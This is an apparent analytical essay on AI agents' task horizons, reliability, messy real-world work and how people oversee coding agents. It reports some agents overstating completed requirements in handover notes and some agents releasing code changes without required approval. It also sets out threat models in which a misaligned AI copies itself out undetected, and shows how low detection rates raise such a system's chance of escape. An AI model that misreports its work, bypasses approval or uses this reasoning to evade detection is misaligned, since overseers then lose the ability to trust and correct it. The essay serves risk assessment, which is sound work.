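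The formula p^n underestimates success when agents correct their own errors, as they often do. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but finds and repairs 90% of those errors. Only 0.1% of steps then do lasting damage, and the task length it can complete half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. Software suits such repair because a failed test reveals the error and the agent can rewrite the code. Some errors can't be undone even if the agent notices them immediately, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person.

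A greater ability to correct earlier mistakes may also explain why people's success rates fall more slowly than agents' as tasks get longer. The people METR timed succeeded at about half of tasks lasting an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded at about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded at more than 20%. Ord suggests this explanation, but notes that the pattern could also arise from combining results from people of different ability.

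Errors can also make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a simple task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave language models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn, they supplied a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best of the Qwen and Gemma models tested made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time.

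Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier part of the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's previous answers was wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added properly to the previous total, even when that total was wrong, so a fall in accuracy could not be an old error carried forward. Accuracy fell steadily as they inserted more errors. Very large models performed almost perfectly in a long conversation that contained no errors, but they too did worse when their earlier answers contained mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will tend to continue a text full of errors with more errors.

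Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen models that reason at length before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Self-conditioning is therefore a weak reason to expect newer agents that reason this way to fail, though it is a good reason not to treat errors as independent in general.

Reasoning also greatly extended what a model could do in one turn. When Sinha and colleagues asked for the sum of many words at once, with at least 80% accuracy, models that answered directly managed at most six. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the p^n formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about 99.99% accuracy per step and Claude's to about 99.95%, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points accounts for a fivefold difference in length. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the task leaves out most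 of what makes real work difficult, so a model that can do it may still fail at a real project.

### Repeated attempts at the same task

The falling failure rate that changed Ord's mind may not occur within any single task. If half of all tasks had a half-life of one hour for an agent and the other half had a half-life of ten hours, the agent would complete 72% of one-hour tasks. If its failure rate were constant and the same for all tasks, that result would imply 7% success on eight-hour tasks. The agent would actually complete 29%, nearly all of them from the easier half. The failure rate would appear to fall even though it was constant within every task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

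Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that if a system's 80% horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon, its logistic curve is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises as the agent works through a task. GPT-5's ratio is 0.18, so we can't tell from its curve which of these is true, even if we measure the curve more precisely.

Repeated attempts at the same task show how consistent an agent is. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría that counted a task as a success only if the agent completed it on all four attempts. On average, this made the 50% horizon about 2.4 times shorter. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard and each attempt were a matter of luck, an agent would need an 84% success rate per attempt to pass all four half the time, which would make the horizon nearly eight times shorter on a curve like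 GPT-5's. Agents are therefore more consistent than their average success rates suggest. At the 2.4 ratio, a system with a 27-hour horizon would succeed on all four attempts for about half of 11-hour tasks.

In Zhao's model, a constant failure rate within each task would make the four-attempt horizon four times shorter. A factor of 2.4 therefore suggests that the failure rate rises as the agent works, the opposite of Ord's later conclusion. But this inference assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, and Zhao's experiments contradict that assumption on a simple task.

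Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chains of arithmetic in which each step used the previous result. The model attempted each of 100 chains eight times at two lengths, 24 and 48 steps, with the first 24 steps identical in both. It got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when they were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop at 48 and 96 steps. The longer lists of numbers in the instructions accounted for most of the drop in Qwen3-8B and about half of it in gpt-oss-20b.

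The same experiment tested the rule that doubling a task's length squares the success rate. The share of Qwen3-8B's attempts that got all 48 steps right was about 50 percentage points lower than the rule predicts from the first 24 steps. These are small models doing arithmetic without tools, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the best agents. The result still shows that a per-step success rate measured on short tasks can badly overstate how well an agent will do on long ones.

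### Harms with many chances and harms with one

How reliable a system must be to be dangerous depends on what happens after a failed attempt. A criminal who uses AI agents to break into company networks can ignore failures and try again. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.9^n, which is 52% after seven attempts, 90% after 22 and 99% after 44.

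A misaligned system might have to copy itself to outside computers without its developer noticing, and a failed attempt would lead the developer to shut it down. If the system has a 90% chance of being stopped at each operation, a plan that needs three operations in a row will succeed once in a thousand times. To have a 90% chance of completing a plan with 100 operations, any of which could expose it, the system would need to succeed at each one about 99.9% of the time.

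These two cases use different columns of the table above. An attacker with unlimited attempts can work with the 10% horizon, which is between 90 and 400 hours, or roughly two to ten working weeks, for a system with a 50% horizon of 27 hours. A system that must not make a mistake is limited to its 99% horizon, which is under half an hour on all three curves. The same system could therefore qualify as long-horizon for one kind of harm and fall far short for the other. The upper figures are extrapolations and apply only to tasks with checkable answers.

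Retrying works less well if the attempts aren't independent. An average success rate of 10% could mean that the agent has a 10% chance against every network, or that it always succeeds against one network in ten and never against the others. METR's repeated runs resemble a mixture of the two. In the second case, an attacker who targets one particular network has a 10% chance of success no matter how many times the agent tries, unless the attacker changes the method. An attacker who will accept any victim still has a 90% chance of at least one success after the agent tries 22 networks chosen at random.

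Some misuse also requires high reliability, because failed attempts can set an attacker back and successful ones can be hard to recognise. A failed break-in may alert the defenders, who then fix the weakness. Someone who follows bad instructions for making a pathogen may lose weeks of laboratory work and not know which step was wrong.

A misaligned system can also fail without being discovered. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, exposes the system with probability c, and otherwise fails unnoticed, so that the system can try again. If it keeps trying and these probabilities stay the same, it eventually succeeds with probability s/(s + c). With s at 10% and every failure detected, c is 90% and the system succeeds 10% of the time. If people detect it on only 10% of attempts, it succeeds half the time, and if they detect it on 1%, it succeeds 91% of the time. Each attempt is equally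 likely to succeed in all three cases, so the difference comes entirely from how often people detect the system.

Detecting a failed attempt also has to lead to action. If 22 companies each run a copy of the same misaligned system, and each copy makes one attempt with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is again 90%. That chance stays near 10% only if the copies act one after another and the first failure leads every company to shut its copy down.

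## Whether test results carry over to messy work

METR's horizons and success rates come almost entirely from tasks that a program can score. Much paid work can't be scored this way. A manager who asks for a better way to train new staff may not know what "better" means, the trainers may disagree, and it may take a year to see whether the change helped. If agents do far worse at this kind of work than at tests, a 27-hour horizon overstates what they can do in the world, both useful and harmful.

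### What makes work messy

Work is messier the more of these features it has:

- The goal is unclear, so part of the job is deciding what to aim for.
- Feedback is slow or ambiguous, so the worker can't tell whether a step helped.
- Other people hold necessary information, have to agree, or want something different.
- The surroundings change while the work is going on.
- Mistakes are expensive or permanent, which rules out trial and error.

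A verifiable task has a result that someone can check quickly and clearly, often with a program. A messy task can still be verifiable. Selling a house involves another person, a changing market and perhaps only one good offer, but the sale price is clear. Some tasks are neither messy nor verifiable. A philosophy essay involves nobody else and a bad draft does no harm, but no program can grade it. Length is also separate from messiness. The C compiler in Cotra's examples was a long project but not a messy one, while telling a colleague that you are cancelling their project takes ten minutes and is messy in nearly every way on the list.

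### Why training favours checkable tasks

Much of AI's recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning. The developer sets a task, has the model attempt it many times, scores each attempt, and adjusts the model to make the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. The developer can score programming attempts by running a set of tests, which takes little enough time and computing power to repeat on an enormous scale.

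Suppose the task is to choose a new research direction, an example that Newsroom America takes from MIT Technology Review. A score might take a year, and it would also depend on luck and on what rival researchers did, so a good choice could score badly. The developer could have people or another model grade the choice immediately, but the training would then reward whatever impresses the grader.

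Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* offers some evidence that training on easily checked tasks has affected the pace of progress. The three measures on which it found an acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where correctness is easy to check automatically and where companies have deliberately sought improvement. Progress did not speed up in the same way on a fourth measure, WeirdML V2, which tests models without external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on working without tools, but warns that it has too little early data on WeirdML to detect a change reliably.

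Evaluators also prefer tasks they can score mechanically. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) calls this a selection bias towards cut-and-dried work, even within computer science. Together, the two preferences mean that the tests mostly cover the kind of work the models have practised most.

### Tasks that call for judgement

METR included some judgement tasks in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that the models were worse than people at scoring arguments, and that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The same article reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations,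 compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

These two verdicts on evaluation design are compatible if a design can meet a minimum standard without being one METR would want to use. "None useful" is hard to interpret without knowing how many human-written designs the same staff would call useful. The change over the year is easier to interpret, and it is an improvement. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, so nobody can say with confidence whether judgement is improving as quickly as coding.

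METR's reports on individual models give examples of poor judgement. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information. A model that optimises the wrong measure can do every later step competently and still produce something worthless, and a test that supplies the measure can't detect this kind of error.

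In a later evaluation, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks". METR based this mainly on information from Anthropic and on a version of a competition to speed up the training of a small language model, whose rules define how success is measured. METR was uncertain, but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

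### Freelance projects and simulated companies

Some work is hard to check automatically but isn't messy in other ways. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gave agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent in October 2025 met that standard on 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

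A rise of that size in 13 months is strong evidence that agents also improve at work a program can't check. But a freelance project usually starts with a brief and ends with a finished product, so the score is much weaker evidence about work in which the agent has to find out what people want or keep several of them in agreement.

*SWE-CoWork* (Lei, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on messy work in a simulated software company, using 101 assignments, each in a different real software project. An agent starts with a short handover and has to discover the requirements by questioning 26 simulated colleagues, who have different responsibilities and limited knowledge, and by reading workplace records that sometimes conflict. According to KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (2026), a German article on the paper, the handover is about 200 words long, an average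 of six colleagues hold the key requirements, and the agent has eight hours. The reference solution adds nearly 3,000 lines of code across 60 files on average, and an assignment counts as complete only if every test passes.

Claude Opus 5.5 passed 63.8% of the new tests and completed seven of the 101 assignments. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.9% and completed eight. None of the other nine models completed more than one. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged zero messages to its colleagues, and so obtained only about 2% of the requirements they held.

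GPT-6 Astra's near-total failure to finish assignments has more to do with the size of the jobs and the strictness of the scoring than with an inability to work with coworkers. In a control experiment, Lei and colleagues gave the agent all the requirements at the start instead of scattering them. Its test pass rate rose by about 16 percentage points, from 62.9% to nearly 79%, but it still completed eight assignments (7.9%), the same number as before. If test failures were independent, completing 7.9% of assignments at a 62.9% pass rate would be like having to pass about 5.5 tests in a row, since 0.629^5.5 is about 0.08. Raising the pass rate to 79% should then have raised completion to about 27%. The lack of any increase suggests that most assignments contain some part the agent gets wrong even with a full specification.

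Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions about a work item to the person responsible, but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. One reason is that it never followed up in 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait. In 56% of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement, the agent had obtained the requirement but failed to implement it correctly. In its handover notes, it reported 826 requirements as finished, but 255 of them, nearly a third, failed their tests.

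A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the colleagues, and real colleagues might be more helpful or less patient. KIberblick also notes that another model, GPT-6 Astra, classified the agents' behaviour, and that the researchers call the links between behaviour and results exploratory.

Two other tests spread the work across several agents or several code repositories. *SWE-Team-Bench* (Wang, Yuan and Jiang, 2026) turns existing bug reports into 250 team tasks. Four or five agents act for different people, such as the programmer, the reviewer and the person in charge of testing, and each has private files and only some of the permissions. The best team fixed the bug in 35.2% of the tasks. When teams of frontier models completed every required review and approval, 63 to 81% of the patches they delivered still failed the official tests, so approval by a chain of agents was weak evidence that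 the work was right. The agents worked with a cut-down version of each project, typically four files, so the scores aren't comparable with those on the original bug reports. *WideSWE* (2026) uses 120 real tasks that require coordinated changes in several repositories, and its best success rate is 42.5%. Agents missed necessary changes, or recognised that work was needed but didn't finish it.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

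Simulated companies are still simulations. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, the company estimated how often its agents complete the research tasks that its own staff give them, without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the results by the estimated time a person would need:

| Human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
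|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures allow a rough comparison with METR's. Fitting METR's logistic curve through the two bands, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as their midpoints, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October. That is a doubling about every five months, slower than METR's 3.6 months, and the October horizon is about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16. Two points determine the curve exactly, leaving no data to check its fit, and the 80% horizons lie well outside the measured range, so only their rough size is meaningful.

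Success also varied widely by type of work. EconoTimes reports 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models for users. An average for "research tasks" therefore hides a threefold difference between jobs in the same company. The contrast isn't a clean comparison between tidy and messy work, because serving code has measurable properties, such as speed and correct output, and monitoring can consist of many short checks that hardly depend on one another.

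The average success rate can also change without any change in the agents. Suppose agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving tasks. If monitoring grows from a fifth of the work people delegate to half, and serving makes up the rest, overall success rises from 36% to 52%. OpenAI's mix of tasks did change during the year, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the rise. Equally, people who come to trust an agent may give it harder problems, so its success rate could stay flat while its ability grows. Grouping tasks by length only partly corrects for these effects, because four-hour tasks differ so much from each other.

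According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI interviewed some of its researchers, who criticised the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop". The researchers said that the ideas they discussed from the development of GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

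### Naam's comparison

Naam uses the data from OpenAI, and figures Google published with its Gemini 4 model, to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, which analysts convert into a METR-style task horizon, even for models METR hasn't measured. Naam compares these estimates with the success rates the two companies report on real work. For the same models, the 80% horizon derived from benchmarks is 33 times as long as the one based on OpenAI's real-work data and 41 times as long as the one based on Google's.

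A second comparison uses the leading edge of the converted scores rather than scores for the same models. On 1 September 2026, the leading edge was 26.7 hours at 80% success. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts, so the gap is widening.

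One of the three objections Naam considers is that the index may be the wrong measure, which is a reasonable objection to the larger ratios. The 26.7-hour figure is an 80% horizon, yet it almost equals the 50% horizon METR measured for the best public models in November. If the ratio between the two horizons is the same for those models as for GPT-5, their 80% horizon is about five hours, so the conversion overstates their 80% horizon about fivefold. The 33-fold ratio is more reliable. Multiplying it by 12 minutes gives a benchmark horizon of 6.6 hours, which is close to what METR's own measurements suggest.

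Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, in which case data from OpenAI and Google understate what the best systems can do. This too affects mainly the larger ratios. A lead for Anthropic wouldn't explain why OpenAI's models do so much worse on OpenAI's tasks than their own benchmark scores predict, but it could mean that the best systems handle real work better than Naam's figures suggest. Public evidence doesn't settle the question. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are level on SWE-CoWork and the Remote Labor Index, but the newer Fable 5.2 scores twice as high on the Remote Labor Index. Anthropic says that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August. According to The Rundown AI, "leading" means completing most of a task under human supervision, which is a different measure from OpenAI's. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October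 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam calls this irresponsible and wants companies to compete on openness.

The remaining objection is that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask for an experiment that cannot work or for data that don't exist, whereas test designers try to remove such tasks. Impossible tasks severely distort an 80% horizon. If one task in five were impossible, a perfect agent would succeed at exactly 80%. If slightly more were impossible, no agent could reach 80%, so none could have an 80% horizon of any length. The table adjusts OpenAI's October figures for hypothetical shares of impossible tasks, dividing both success rates by the share of tasks that are possible and fitting the curve again.

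| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon on the rest | 80% horizon on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 20% | 4.1 hours | 44 minutes |
| 40% | 7.4 hours | 2.4 hours |

Impossible tasks could therefore explain much of the gap, but it would be surprising if 40% of the tasks were impossible, and even that share leaves the horizons well below METR's. The success rate for monitoring training runs was 79%, so at most 21% of those tasks were impossible.

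Different ways of estimating task length may also contribute. METR times professionals who are new to a project. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, a task listed as three hours might take METR's professionals a whole day, and the internal horizons would look too short compared with METR's.

Naam is right that benchmark horizons don't describe real research work, but the size of the gap is much less certain than ratios such as 33 and 41 imply. Assuming that up to a fifth of tasks are impossible, the calculations here put METR's horizons at roughly six to 18 times those inside OpenAI. An assessor who reads "27 hours" as more than a day of ordinary, unsupervised work in a company probably overestimates the system's horizon by about that factor.

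### Which dangerous activities are checkable

For catastrophic risk, the size of the gap in office work matters less than whether the dangerous activity resembles a test. Most such activities have parts that do and parts that don't:

| Activity | Quick, clear feedback | Judgement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into a computer network | Whether the attack gives access | Whether the defenders have noticed |
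| Copying a model to outside computers | Whether the copy runs | Whether anyone will trace it, and how to keep it running |
| Speeding up AI research | Whether training reaches the same score faster | Which directions are worth pursuing |
| Making a biological weapon | Some steps of computer-based design | Laboratory work with slow, ambiguous results, and obtaining materials without arousing suspicion |
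| Mass fraud | Whether victims pay | How to move the money without attracting attention |
| Gaining control of a government or large company | Very little | Alliances, trust, timing and the reactions of rivals |

Computer intrusion is the clearest case in which strong test results should carry over, because an attacker can often copy the target software and let an agent fail against it thousands of times before touching the real system. Nobody can copy a government for practice in this way, so the gap between tests and messy work offers some reassurance about AI systems that would have to outmanoeuvre institutions. It offers very little about systems that find and exploit software flaws.

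An activity that involves people isn't necessarily hard for AI systems. A fraudster who sends a million messages gets fast feedback and can keep whatever wording works. Persuading a particular official over several months is harder because feedback is slow, there is little chance to test different wordings, and the official can become suspicious.

Stealth is difficult for a related reason. An attacker finds out at once when an attack fails, but sees no change when defenders notice and decide to watch quietly. A system trying to escape human control would get almost no signal about whether it had been detected, which matters most to its success, and would have had few real opportunities to practise. Weak judgement in the agent is a much smaller obstacle to misuse, because a person can supply the judgement it lacks.

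Poor performance at messy work can itself be dangerous. In some of Wang and colleagues' team tasks, a change needed approval from an agent that could not read the records it was supposed to check. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 agents waited for the approval until they ran out of turns. Teams of GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V3.2 agents usually released the change without it. Both responses lower a team's score for following the process, but releasing unapproved changes would be much more dangerous if a company used such agents to run a power grid.

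## Acting without human oversight

A coding agent that asks its owner before every command seems less autonomous than one that never asks. But if the owner clicks "approve" without reading, both agents run the same commands. People use the word "autonomy" for three things that can differ within a single system:

- what the system may do without a person's approval, which its owner can often change with a setting;
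- what it could do without a person's help, which depends on its abilities;
- how closely people supervise it in practice.

### Levels named by the user's role

Scales of automation are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces them to a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment. For AI agents, it adopts the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), each named after the role left to the user. *Levels of Autonomy* illustrates all five with the same request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022, given to one agent whose model, tools and computer stay the same.

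| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms and summarises pages on request. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. They divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, and asks the user which literature to explore and whether its sources are reliable. The user can comment or pause it but can't take over. |
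| 4 | Approver | The agent chooses its own sources and data. It asks only for things like passwords, or a yes or no on the report's format. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read its activity log and press an emergency off-switch. |

The names of Feng and colleagues' levels are easy to confuse with those of an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents alongside theirs. Morris and colleagues name their levels after the AI's role, so their "consultant" is an AI that helps only when a person calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, the consultant is the person, while the agent runs the project.

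Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent that can only use a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day unsupervised. They are right that developers can decide how much an agent may do alone, but their proposed test measures capability. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate is too low, the evaluators repeat the tasks with a user who gives approvals, then with one who also gives advice, and so on. The agent's autonomy level is based on the least user involvement it needs to succeed often enough. A more capable agent that needed less help would therefore be rated more autonomous, even if its developer had not changed when it must ask permission.

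The levels have also been hard to use. When Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) piloted them for a survey of software developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, participants found them difficult and slow to interpret. The survey therefore used a plain five-point scale from close supervision to independent work.

### The interval between checks

The oversight interval, the time or number of actions between one human check and the next, is useful because it can be measured. In the ten-day run at Salesforce, it was one day, or about 21 of the agent's cycles.

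Nijkamp and colleagues describe the setting they study with the inequality A ≪ H, where A is the interval between a person's checks and H is the length of the whole task. The inequality means that the task is too long for a person to attend to throughout, so the agent has to keep itself going between checks. In their run, A was one day and H was ten. The inequality would mislead anyone who used it to measure autonomy. If a supervisor checked every ten minutes for ten days, the ratio of A to H would be 1 to 1,440, which satisfies the inequality far better than the 1 to 10 of daily checks, although the supervision is much closer. If nobody checked until the end, A would equal H and the inequality would fail, although this agent would be the least supervised of the three.

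When assessing risk, it is useful to compare the oversight interval with the time it takes for harm to become irreversible. A person who checks daily can stop an experiment that would waste its budget over a week, but even checking every ten minutes is too slow to stop an agent from deleting a company's database, which takes seconds. To prevent harm that fast, a person has to approve each action before the agent takes it.

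Nijkamp and colleagues' own definition of autonomy, the share of decisions an agent takes without a person, has a different weakness. Their agent stored the person's answers as "standing decisions" and applied them every time it woke, so one answer could govern dozens of later choices, all of which would be attributed to the agent in a simple count. Decisions also differ in importance, and choosing a variable's name shouldn't count as much as choosing what to build.

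Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) partly deals with this by separating decisions about what to do from decisions about how to do it. It covers about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, or about 16 when the agent also made most of the planning decisions and about eight when the user kept control of execution. A model read the transcripts to judge who made each decision, and the study left out sessions that ran without a user present, which matter most here.

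### How people supervise agents at work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports the length of Claude Code's turns. A turn ends when Claude Code finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Turn length is only a rough guide to the oversight interval, because a user may watch the agent throughout a turn or may start the next turn without reading the last one's results.

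Users gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, and those with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. That's plausible, since people rarely interrupt work they aren't following, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. It is also unknown how many of the experienced users' other 91% of turns anyone was watching.

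Among customers who build their own products on Anthropic's models, the share of actions with some human involvement also fell with task complexity, from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none.

Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". Its main evidence is that the longest turns lengthened smoothly, without jumping when a new model came out. This is suggestive at best, because changes in the product and its users could also have made the increase smooth. If Anthropic is right, a change in people's habits or a company's default settings could make unsupervised runs much longer without any advance in the models.

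In September 2026 OpenAI reported heavier use by its own staff, with its research organisation using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents' total running time had been less than the staff's. The ratio measures running time, so time an agent spends stuck in a loop counts the same as productive work. It also doesn't reveal the oversight interval, since one researcher could be running several agents at once while another leaves a single agent on overnight. But it does limit how much attention the agents can get, because even researchers who did nothing except supervise would have about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work.

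Over the previous six months, humans still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Some of these interventions may have saved time without being necessary. OpenAI interprets the results to mean that agents still need significant steering, especially on complex tasks. This need for steering is more reassuring about loss of control than about misuse, because a criminal can steer an agent just as a researcher does.

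### Whether a setting can mark a level of danger

One objection to using independence from oversight as a criterion is that oversight can change while the model's abilities stay the same. A Claude Code user can turn approvals off with a keyboard shortcut and turn them on again a minute later, and it seems odd to say that the model moved into a more dangerous class and back in that time.

An agent's capability largely determines how much human oversight people are tempted to remove. People don't leave an agent running overnight if it loses track of its task after ten minutes. As agents improve, a person who has to approve every step becomes the slowest part of the process, and requiring their approval holds back more work.

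Many users already let AI agents act without approving each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and that 62% of users had at some point either bypassed the checks or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 incident reports, found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of the incidents. Users accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session.

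Companies also face pressure to remove human oversight. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. In this mode an automated classifier reviews each action in place of the user, and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic says that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). Early adopters may have been more productive anyway, but a company that believes the figure has a strong commercial reason to stop having a person review each action.

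Developers sometimes strengthen oversight despite pressure to reduce it. In July 2026, OpenAI described a model designed to work autonomously for very long periods that had behaved in unwanted ways during limited internal use. The company paused access, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access under monitoring. It has also had to extend its monitoring of internal agents after a security incident.

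In that case one organisation controlled the setting, but when a company sells an agent to the public, each customer chooses it. Among the 203 developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained only 2%. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action in the survey. A company that relies on its customers' supervision therefore has to plan for the least careful of them, unless it can enforce the setting itself.

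This answer assumes that a person controls the setting. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* uses the term "rogue deployment" for agents that run without human knowledge or permission. The abilities of these agents and the security around them matter far more than anyone's preferences.

### Approval without review

The objection also assumes that requiring approval reduces danger. Oversight is nominal if a person formally approves each action, and effective if that person would probably notice a harmful action and stop it in time. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, but this doesn't show much by itself because most commands are safe. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the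 time. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic sells the product that did better. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Even if developers at work caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss most of them.

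Further evidence comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for open-source projects. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 28% to 42%, while the number of comments per review fell by 22%. The study had no direct measure of code quality, so it can't rule out that the agents' code improved. But if better code were the cause, approval should have risen with the date, and it tracked the number of reviews a person had done much more closely.

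Careful review of an agent's code also doesn't guarantee careful review of its actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code often approved at least one type of action without a close look. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. An agent can read a password file or delete data without leaving a trace in the code it submits.

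Fatigue and uninformative requests are both part of the explanation. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a request to run a file called setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the file contains. People do push back when they can see what they are deciding. Claude Code users, for example, reject 39% of the plans it presents. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that scrutiny varied with trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so a system shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference. If an agent stores a person's answers and reuses them, one hurried "yes" could apply for the rest of a long project.

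### One run with approvals on and off

Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer who started an agent at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. Under Claude Code's original settings, the agent asked for approval before every command and file change, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains. It would have stopped at its first request and waited for the engineer to reply.

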